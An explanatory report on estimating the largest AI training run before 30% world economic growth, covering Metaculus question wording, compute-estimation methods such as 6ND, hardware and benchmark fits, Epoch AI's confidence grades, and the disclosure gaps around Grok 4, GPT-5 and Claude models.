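# Estimating the largest AI training run before transformative economic growth

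## What is being estimated

The estimate is of how large the world's biggest AI training run will have become by the time AI makes the world economy grow much faster than it ever has, if that ever happens. Size here means training compute, the amount of arithmetic that computers do to produce an AI model. Training compute has grown very quickly since about 2010, and researchers find it easier to measure and project than the abilities of the models because it depends on chips, electricity and money. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about whether AI will ever speed up economic growth that much.

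### Compute and training runs

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. A cluster of chips that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, does 10²⁵ FLOP. Writers often use "FLOPS" for both quantities. The numbers are so large that forecasters usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

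Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains training as a kind of mass trial and error. A model starts in a random state. It makes a guess about an example, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next guess on a similar example will be a little better. Each guess and adjustment requires arithmetic, so the total amount grows with the size of the model and the number of examples. For a language model, most of this arithmetic has traditionally been in pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training is whatever training follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

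A training run is the whole process that produces one model, though people differ on whether to count post-training. The choice used to make little difference, but it now matters more. On *End of pre-training era for language models*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, one participant said they had been wrong to expect pretraining to keep dominating, because compute for reinforcement learning had grown much faster than expected. Still, if a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, counting both only doubles the total. That adds about a third of an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

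Some past runs give a sense of scale. In early 2019 the users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, gave a 70% chance that somebody would train an AI with Avogadro's number of operations, about 6 × 10²³, before the end of that year, but nobody did. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about half that, 3 × 10²³ FLOP. *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) collected forecasts centred on 1.3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Metaculus later settled the question at 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 70 times GPT-3. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶ in the data of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute. Estimates for its successor, Grok 4, are about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 1,700 times what GPT-3 took five years earlier.

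### Rapid growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It can double because people make twice as many things or because they make things worth twice as much. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that past growth has involved both.

According to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), world output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. At that rate the economy doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year it would double in less than three years, and would grow about as much in one year as it now does in a decade. Davidson calls growth of 30% a year "explosive growth", and "rapid growth" means the same thing in this report.

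The 30% figure comes from an analogy with the Industrial Revolution. A Metaculus question by the user nostramus quotes the analogy from Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential draft report on AI timelines. By her rough figures, world growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. She defined transformative AI as software that could bring about another tenfold acceleration. From the present 2 to 3%, that gives 20 to 30%, and forecasters took the top of the range.

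The 30% threshold is a round multiple of the usual growth rate. There is no basis in economic theory for treating it as a tipping point, and a year of 28% growth would be almost as unusual. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires software that could speed up growth tenfold if people used it wherever that would be profitable. A system could meet her definition while regulation or slow adoption kept actual growth at 5%. A forecast of measured GWP is therefore stricter than a forecast of transformative AI in her sense.

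*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, still uses the 30% threshold. So does *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), by Potlogea and Ho, which contrasts it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) uses a lower threshold. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US output per person rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. They put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner, so they break even if the probability of winning is 20%. That probability does not apply to the 30% threshold, which is twice the growth rate and covers the whole world.

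### The question as Metaculus puts it

The plainest statement of the problem is the Metaculus question *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, which opened on 27 January 2023. Forecasters estimate the number of FLOP in the largest machine-learning training run before that year. The answer scale runs from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰, and the question stays open until 2200. Only seven to nine forecasters have answered it, and their median in mid-2026 was between about 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³⁰.

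The Metaculus question's title has changed at least once. By July 2026 it referred to the first year in which GWP "exceeds 30% of its peak". Taken literally, this happens in any ordinary year. The sensible reading is 30% above the previous peak. An older Metaculus question, *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), uses that comparison, as does *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, about a wager by an economist who doubts that rapid growth will come by 2043.

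During a recovery from a slump, growth over the previous year is higher than growth over the previous peak. If a war or a pandemic cut world output by a quarter and the next year restored it, output would grow by 33% in that year, but the world would be no richer than before the slump. Measuring from the peak excludes such recoveries. The Manifold question *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* has the fullest set of rules for this test. If the peak so far is $100 trillion, a later year must exceed $130 trillion after adjustment for inflation, based on figures from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or a similarly credible body. One reader there recalled growth of 9% from 2020 to 2021, and another replied that output in 2021 was only about 2.6% above the earlier peak.

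The title plainly refers to the number of operations that chips actually carried out. Many forecasters instead use effective compute, which multiplies actual FLOP by the gain from better algorithms since some reference year. Confusing the two can shift an answer by several orders of magnitude. In the discussion under Matthew Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* (2023), a critic put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about two orders of magnitude. Barnett replied that he meant effective FLOP, and that the step was plausibly closer to three by that measure. His central estimate for training a transformative system was 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. If algorithms had become a thousand times more efficient by the time somebody built the system, the actual run would need 10²⁹ FLOP, which is the kind of figure Metaculus asks for.

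The title also covers any training run, whether or not it contributes to the growth. If a modest run with clever methods produced the system that transforms the economy, and a rival's much larger run produced a disappointing model, the rival's run would still be the answer. The largest run is therefore at least as large as the run that produced the transformative system, provided both finished before the first year of rapid growth. It will usually be much larger, because developers keep training larger models in the time between training a system and seeing its effects in economic statistics. If 2038 were the first year of rapid growth, the answer would be the largest run up to the end of 2037, even if the decisive model dated from 2034.

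*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages that forecasters often conflate: capability, deployment, and the transformation of society. Training compute bears most directly on capability, whereas GWP growth belongs to the last stage. People can expect long gaps between stages. In a survey of AI researchers that the paper cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

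If rapid growth never comes, there is no "first year" and the question has no answer. That outcome is plausible. In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), the crowd gives only a 58% chance of a year of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI. Any FLOP estimate is therefore conditional on rapid growth happening, and excludes futures in which developers train on 10³⁵ FLOP and the economy still grows at 4% forever. A forecaster who thinks such futures are likely could, without contradiction, give a fairly low estimate, because on that view rapid growth arrives either early or not at all.

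### What a base rate can mean here

There are no past cases of AI-driven rapid growth, so the largest training run before it can't be estimated by averaging earlier examples. This rules out the base rate that forecasters often start with, which is how often similar things have happened before. For example, if a river flooded in 6 of the last 100 winters, 6% is a reasonable first guess for next winter.

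Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, turns roughly 125 years without rapid growth into a chance of just under 1% for the next year. But this gives no estimate of training compute in FLOP, and it depends heavily on which period of history is used. In *The Great Inflection*, a debate published in Asterisk, a sceptic observes that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each remade material life while US growth stayed near 2% a year. The other side replies that growth has accelerated before and could do so again. Both are right about the history, as Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*: output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, but world growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000.

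Forecasters can use the record of an input, training compute. It has many data points, and its near-term growth depends on chip factories, power stations and budgets that outsiders can partly see in advance. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues for treating the continuation of such trends as the baseline, and projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which is growth of roughly four times a year. In this subject, "base rate" means that trend, a default expectation about how fast the largest run grows. It does not show how large a run must be to change the economy.

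### Two routes to an answer

Something has to supply the missing information, and there are two ways to do it.

The date route begins with a forecast of when rapid growth will arrive, from whatever source: economic models, surveys, a prediction market. The forecaster then reads the compute trend at that date. With C₀ for the largest run today and g for its yearly growth factor, the largest run after t years is

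C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* finds that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Someone who expected rapid growth in 2031 could use a figure near that as their estimate. If compute grows fourfold a year, an error of one year in the date changes the estimate by a factor of four, and an error of ten years changes it by a factor of a million. The Metaculus crowd's date for 130% of the previous peak is 2055, with a range from 2035 to 2123. Continuing fourfold growth from 2030 to 2055 would give about 10⁴⁴ FLOP, which is beyond any plausible budget. For all but the earliest dates, estimating the largest run from the date of rapid growth therefore requires a judgement about when compute growth will slow.

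The requirement route begins from the other end, with an estimate of how much training would suffice. Karnofsky describes the best-known version, Cotra's "biological anchors": work out what it would cost to train a model comparable to a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, then find when developers could afford it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has a similar structure, with a different way of reaching the requirement. In both, the requirement falls over time as algorithms improve. Let R₀ be the requirement with today's algorithms and a the factor by which it shrinks each year. The largest run meets the requirement after

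t* = log(R₀ / C₀) / log(g × a)

years. Some round numbers, chosen only for convenience, make this concrete. Say the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP, the requirement is 10³², compute grows fourfold a year and the requirement shrinks by a factor of 2.5. The gap of five orders of magnitude then closes at one order a year. After five years the largest run has grown to about 10³⁰ FLOP, and the requirement has fallen to the same figure.

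That is still not the answer to the Metaculus question, because the economy has yet to respond. If rapid growth follows two years later, the largest run will have grown another sixteenfold by then, to about 1.6 × 10³¹. A commenter on Barnett's post called this last step "a giant missing link" in his argument. Barnett agreed that the post had neglected it, though he said the long tail of his forecast made room for such delays.

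Both routes use the compute trend, so an error in the trend affects both. The dates in the date route are also not always independent evidence, because some of the people who supply them already have compute models in mind. Agreement between the two routes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The requirement route also assumes, as Karnofsky acknowledges, that computing power is the bottleneck. Developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a model enough attempts at the tasks that matter, and one of these may be harder to get than chips. In that case, the largest run would exceed the estimated requirement without a surge in economic growth, and would keep getting larger until developers overcame the real obstacle.

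## Estimating the compute of one training run

Both routes extrapolate from C₀, the compute of the largest training run so far, so they first require measuring individual runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) tested several profilers, programs that tally a model's operations as it runs, and found none that could reliably measure a training run's compute. Some developers publish a compute figure. For other models, outsiders have to estimate it from developers' disclosures or from leaks.

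Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation behind its database of models, describes three ways to estimate the compute of a training run. People who know the model's size and the amount of its training data can count the operations. If they know only about the hardware, they can multiply its speed by the length of the run. If the developer has disclosed neither, they can make a rough estimate from the model's scores on standard tests.

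### Counting operations

A language model's parameters are numbers arranged in layers. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running total. This calculation, called the forward pass, produces a prediction. It takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

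In training, a backward pass follows. At each layer the computer calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters, which gives the adjustment. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that for its own adjustment. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore costs 4N, the two passes together cost 6N, and training on D tokens costs

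C ≈ 6 × N × D

Text counts twice in D if a developer trains on it twice. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the figure of 6N per token, which is still the standard approximation.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) supplies both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

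Meta reports the same figure for pretraining. The match is weak evidence that the formula is accurate, because developers mostly calculate their figures with the same formula. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists compute figures for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, that equal 6ND to three digits. Measured compute would be unlikely to match the formula that closely.

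The formula omits some arithmetic, mainly attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context window (the stretch of text it works on at once). Kaplan and colleagues count 2N + 2lwd FLOP per token for a forward pass, where l is the number of layers, w is the length of the window in tokens, and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent one token inside it. In a standard design N is about 12ld², so attention adds a fraction w/(12d). Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and its main pretraining used a window of about 8,000 tokens, so attention adds about 4%, which is too small to matter here. With the window of 131,072 tokens that Meta used in a later stage, it adds about 67%.

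Smaller models have a smaller width, so attention takes a larger share of their training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses 6ND to estimate 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 30% more, for a model with the same number of parameters and tokens. Attention probably accounts for much of the difference.

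The formula can also overestimate compute. Google's original transformer, the 2017 design that current language models are based on, had 213 million parameters and processed 25,000 tokens in each of 300,000 training steps. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ by adding up the arithmetic layer by layer. Most of the difference comes from the model's embeddings, which are tables of the numbers that represent each token. The entries count as parameters, but looking them up takes no arithmetic. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's group left embeddings out of N, while the later Chinchilla study included them. The choice hardly matters for the largest models, because embeddings are a small share of their parameters. An embedding table for Llama 3.1 405B has about 2 billion entries, half a percent of the model's total.

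A far bigger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models. These models have parts split into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters, as both *ÜberWeb* and Epoch AI use it. For example, a model that has a trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Using the full trillion in the formula would give ten times as much. If a developer announces only the total parameter count, the estimator has to guess what share is active.

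### Working from chips and time

Where the model's size or data is secret, the hardware may not be. The formula is then

C ≈ number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia's H100, for example, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, calculates that this allows at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. Data sheets often also list a higher speed, which assumes that many of the numbers are zero. That speed is relevant for running a finished model, but not for estimating training compute.

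Chips in a real training run perform well below their peak. They wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and the work never divides perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilization for large runs, but some runs fall outside that range. Its 2022 guide cites about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. When Epoch AI analysed what had driven the growth of training compute, only 22 models in its database had utilization estimates, and these showed a slight upward trend. Still, an estimator who assumes 40% when the true figure is between 30 and 50% will be wrong by at most a third.

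Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's blog post mentioned that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 was an Nvidia chip, and a V100-day is one such chip running for one day, so 250 chips for ten days and 50 chips for fifty days come to the same thing. With a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 30%, the estimate is

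2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Only the 2,500 figure came from OpenAI. The peak speed depends on the number format, which the blog post did not mention. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company would probably have wanted the fastest option by 2020. It chose a utilization at the low end because the V100 reaches its 16-bit peak only when a model's dimensions suit the chip.

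GPT-4 is a harder case, since OpenAI has published neither its size nor its hardware. The figures in circulation go back to Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article in the newsletter SemiAnalysis that drew on unnamed sources. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the leaked data suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, list the A100's 16-bit peak as 312 trillion FLOP/s. For utilization, the only source is *GPT-4 Tokens*, an unofficial repost of the leaked details, which gives 32 to 36%. Taking 95 days and 35%,

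25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The lowest reported values of time and utilization give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and the highest give 2.4 × 10²⁵. This range covers only the spread within one leak, and all of it would shift if the number of chips was wrong. The repost's own total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ and Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10²⁵ aren't independent confirmation, because they start from much the same inputs. An error would also affect other estimates, since people use GPT-4 as a unit of measurement. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month, and that number would halve if GPT-4 had taken twice the compute.

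*GPT-4 Tokens* attributes the low utilization partly to failures that forced OpenAI to restart from a saved copy of the model. Anyone who multiplies by calendar days needs a utilization that includes such losses. Meta's figure of 41% for Llama 3.1 405B measures speed only while training was running, and its paper also lists 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from chip memory. At that speed, 400 trillion FLOP/s on each of 16,384 H100s, the run would take about 67 days without stopping, so the real run must have taken longer.

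Training compute can also be estimated from a budget instead of a chip count. For Mistral Large, a 2024 model, Epoch AI divided the known cost of training by a cloud company's hourly price per chip to get the number of chip-hours, then used that to estimate about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The price adds another source of uncertainty, because large customers seldom pay the listed rate.

When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers counting operations because this requires no guess about utilization. For the few models in its 2022 guide that allowed both, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but the comparison could only include models whose developers disclosed a lot.

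### Reading compute off benchmark scores

For many commercial models, outsiders can do neither calculation, but they do have the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Larger runs tend to produce higher scores, so a score is some evidence of the run's size.

Epoch AI starts with models whose compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near full marks. In its simplest form the curve is

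s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where s is the score as a fraction, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the value of log C at which a model gets half the questions right. Turning this around gives the compute of a model from its score:

log C = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Scores near the top of the scale give imprecise estimates of compute, because the curve is nearly flat there. At a score of 50%, one extra percentage point raises the estimate of log C by about 0.04/k. At 95%, it raises the estimate by about 0.21/k, five times as much, and a one-point difference can easily be due to chance. Epoch AI therefore repeats the estimate on every benchmark the model has a score on and takes the median.

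To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of one known model at a time and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third too low, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method can distinguish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP from one of 10²⁶, but it can't rank two models trained with similar compute. Several well-known estimates come from this method, including 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

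The method assumes the unknown model needed about as much compute as the known ones to reach a given score. Because algorithms improve, a curve fitted to older models will overstate the compute of a recent one. To limit this, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation while answering and so score higher without a larger training run.

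These estimates are unsuitable for studying how compute affects scores, because the estimator chose the compute to put the model on the curve, or close to it once the median is taken over several benchmarks. Adding such a model to the data makes the relationship look tighter than it is, and the model could never have provided evidence against it. The estimates would also distort a study of algorithmic progress. If a model scores highly because of better training methods, this method attributes the score to compute, which hides the improvement the study is meant to measure. Epoch AI's database records how each estimate was made so that researchers can filter these out.

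### Confidence grades

Epoch AI attaches one of three grades to each record in its database. Each grade stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Grade | True value lies within a factor of | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reports the compute, or only the utilization is missing |
| Likely | 10 | An important detail is missing, such as the number format |
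| Speculative | about 31 | The estimate depends almost entirely on plausible ranges or secondhand reports |

The factors are about 3, 10 and 30. A training run can seem well documented and still miss the top grade, as happened with MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers trained it for a week on a single V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. Those missing details alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

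The grade applies to the least certain of three entries: compute, number of parameters and dataset size. A model whose compute is well known can therefore get a poor grade because its dataset size is unknown.

*Estimation* gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record. Taken literally, that grade puts GPT-4's compute between 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is only about twice GPT-3's compute, which is hard to believe given how much better GPT-4 was and how much hardware OpenAI had by then. The grade describes a broad category of records, so it is a poor error bar for a particular model. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses different labels, and GPT-4 has the middle one, "low-precision".

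### What counts as part of the run

Two people with perfect information could still report different figures for the same model, because they have to decide what to include and how to count operations. Chips usually do a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, and some authors count the pair as a single operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, as chip makers do for their peak speeds. Mixing the conventions introduces a factor-of-two error.

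**Number format.** Computers can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer, and recent chips work faster with shorter numbers. Epoch AI counts one operation as one FLOP whatever the format, and for older models it counts integer operations the same way. The format doesn't affect an estimate made with the formula 6ND, because the same model and data need the same number of operations. It matters a great deal in a hardware estimate, which depends on the chip's peak speed in the format used. It also affects comparisons over time. If developers switch to a format that doubles the speed of their chips, they can do twice as many FLOP for the same money, but each operation is less precise.

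**Reinforcement learning.** The factor of 6 is for pretraining. *Neural Thickets* (2026) calculates the equivalent for two common reinforcement-learning methods. GRPO uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token: 2 for the model's forward pass, 2 for a reference copy's forward pass, and 4 for the backward pass. PPO also trains a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an answer will score. The critic's forward and backward passes add 6, for a total of 14. An estimator who used 6 would count only three quarters of the compute for GRPO and less than half for PPO. The number of tokens is also harder to find, because the model writes many answers to each question and developers seldom publish how many.

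Epoch AI records finetuning, or further training of a pretrained model, in a separate column, and often has to rely on the developers' own names for each phase. The distinction hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta deliberately kept post-training simple. For recent models, however, Transformer reports that post-training is becoming comparable in cost to pretraining.

**Synthetic data.** Developers often train one model on text that another has written, or train it to match another model's predictions. Epoch AI asks whether the compute for a larger model should count towards a smaller one trained this way. *Scaling with Collapse* lists Google's Gemma 3 12B at 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP by itself. Adding the forward passes of the larger "teacher" model raises this to 2.46 × 10²⁴, and adding the teacher's own training raises it to 5.80 × 10²⁴, more than four times the original figure.

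Counting the teacher's forward passes is reasonable, because they were run to train this particular model. Including the teacher's own training is harder to defend when the aim is to find the largest run, because that training was a separate run and is already a candidate. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models. If its training compute were added to each of theirs, the 8-billion-parameter model would be credited with slightly more compute than the 405-billion-parameter one.

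**Continued pretraining.** After the main stage, developers often continue the same kind of training on different data. Meta did this to lengthen the context window of Llama 3.1 405B from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. This compute belongs in the total because it trains the same model in the same way. Meta describes the 15.6 trillion tokens as part of the main stage, so the figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ seems to exclude the extension. If the extension used a twentieth as many tokens, it would add roughly 8%, mostly from ordinary processing of those tokens and the rest from the extra attention that a longer context requires.

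**Experiments.** Before the final run, developers train many trial versions, and some attempts fail. In its guide, Epoch AI advises leaving these out, partly because developers hardly ever report them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total compute used to develop a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The Metaculus question is about a single training run, so experiments don't count there either. However, they use the same chips, so a company that devotes more compute to them has less left for its largest run.

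**Reuse of a base model.** When a developer builds on an existing model, Epoch AI includes the compute used to train the original. If a company took a base model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trained it for another 10²⁴, the result would count as 3.1 × 10²⁵, even though the company did only 3% of the training itself. This makes sense for judging what went into a model, since its abilities come from all of its training. To keep such models from filling its list of those above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI doesn't count separate releases built on the same base. But if a developer kept training one model for years, the model's recorded compute would grow with every stage and could pass 10²⁷ FLOP without any single stage coming close to that.

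## Finding the largest run when developers do not publish

Finding the largest run so far means comparing compute estimates for all the candidates, but many have none because the leading AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. The public record, maintained mainly by Epoch AI, therefore shows the largest run that outsiders have been able to estimate, and a larger one may exist.

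### The Grok 4 estimate

In September 2026, Epoch AI's key findings still listed xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The findings don't include the calculation behind that figure, but the hardware formula can convert it to chip time. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, an H100 does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so Grok 4 would have taken about 15 million chip-days, which is 100,000 chips for five months or 200,000 for two and a half.

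xAI had hardware on that scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips together have the peak speed of 300,000 H100s. Colossus 1 and its neighbour Colossus 2 reached about 550,000 by the end of 2025, after xAI had released Grok 4.

Other estimates of xAI's largest run differ widely. In October 2025, Transformer reported a claim that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It called the claim dubious and cited other estimates closer to 10²⁶. The higher figure would have occupied all 300,000 H100-equivalents for more than three months, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and the same utilization. That is possible, but it would have left xAI very little compute for experiments or for serving its users. Epoch AI's figure is five times the lower estimate and half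 the higher one, and it could plausibly be off by a factor of two in either direction.

### How the gaps bias the record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, selected 62 AI systems and looked for a training-compute estimate for each in the public data available on 12 August 2026, mostly from Epoch AI and Our World in Data. Of these systems, 35 were open-weight, meaning anyone could download their parameters, and 27 were closed. All the open-weight systems had an estimate, but 19 of the closed systems had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

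Costa chose systems for an analysis meant to link compute to capability, and he lists four known systems that he left out, so the share of closed models without an estimate could be higher or lower across the whole industry. But the split between open and closed models has an obvious cause. The 6ND formula requires only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Anyone who releases a model's parameters discloses the first number and usually publishes the second.

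Costa found estimates for 43 of the 62 systems. He points out that whether an estimate exists depends on the developer, its policy on access and the year. The missing systems are disproportionately recent models from companies with a great deal of compute, which are the most likely to include the largest run. The chance that the largest run in the sample is among the 43 is therefore probably lower than the roughly 70% it would be if the gaps were random.

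Some closed developers' training runs are easier to estimate than others'. Epoch AI knows a lot about xAI's data centres, is less certain about Anthropic's compute, and is unsure what share of Google's chips goes to Google DeepMind. Grok 4 may therefore have the largest estimated training run partly because xAI's hardware is unusually visible.

Picking the largest of several uncertain estimates also creates an error in the other direction, because the largest estimate tends to be too high. Suppose two runs used the same compute and each estimate had a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value, which is Epoch AI's "confident" grade. The larger estimate would typically be about 1.5 times the true value. This bias is modest compared with the effect of leaving out a year of closed models.

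Gaps in the record affect comparisons over time the most. More than a year after Grok 4, the record still showed no larger training run. Developers may not have trained a larger model, or one may have done so without disclosing it. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so a lack of growth in the record since then is weak evidence of a slowdown.

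### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

When a developer did not publish a flagship model's training compute, forecasters used to assume that it was more than the previous model's. This worked well for OpenAI up to GPT-4. According to Transformer, each new GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and another increase of that size would have put GPT-5's pretraining at about 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. GPT-4.5 was a large pretrained model and a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

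One reason for the reversal was a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI might have had to commit half its chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve its users and run experiments. Serving users took 44% of its compute, by one estimate.

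The other reason was that OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning on top of an existing model gave comparable improvements for a small fraction of the cost of a larger pretraining run. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something better by the summer, which was enough time to train a strong reasoning model but not to scale up pretraining by another order of magnitude.

Transformer describes the comparison as one of pretraining compute. OpenAI probably used more post-training compute on GPT-5, which would narrow the gap, or close it if the amount were large enough. Even so, a forecaster can no longer assume that each flagship uses at least as much compute as the last.

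A model's abilities also became a less reliable guide to the size of its training run. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but had a smaller pretraining run. Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result while its rivals improved their algorithms. The Metaculus question is about the largest run, so the relevant model in late 2025 was probably Grok 4, even for someone who thought GPT-5 was better.

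### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published the pretraining loss of successive Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, was also the lead author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper that gave the factor of 6N.

A statement about compute is more useful for this purpose, though it circulated in slightly different versions. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, attributes it to Kaplan. The same site's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* attributes it to Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who made it on the same day. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum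 LessWrong, links to his clarification that the figure includes post-training.

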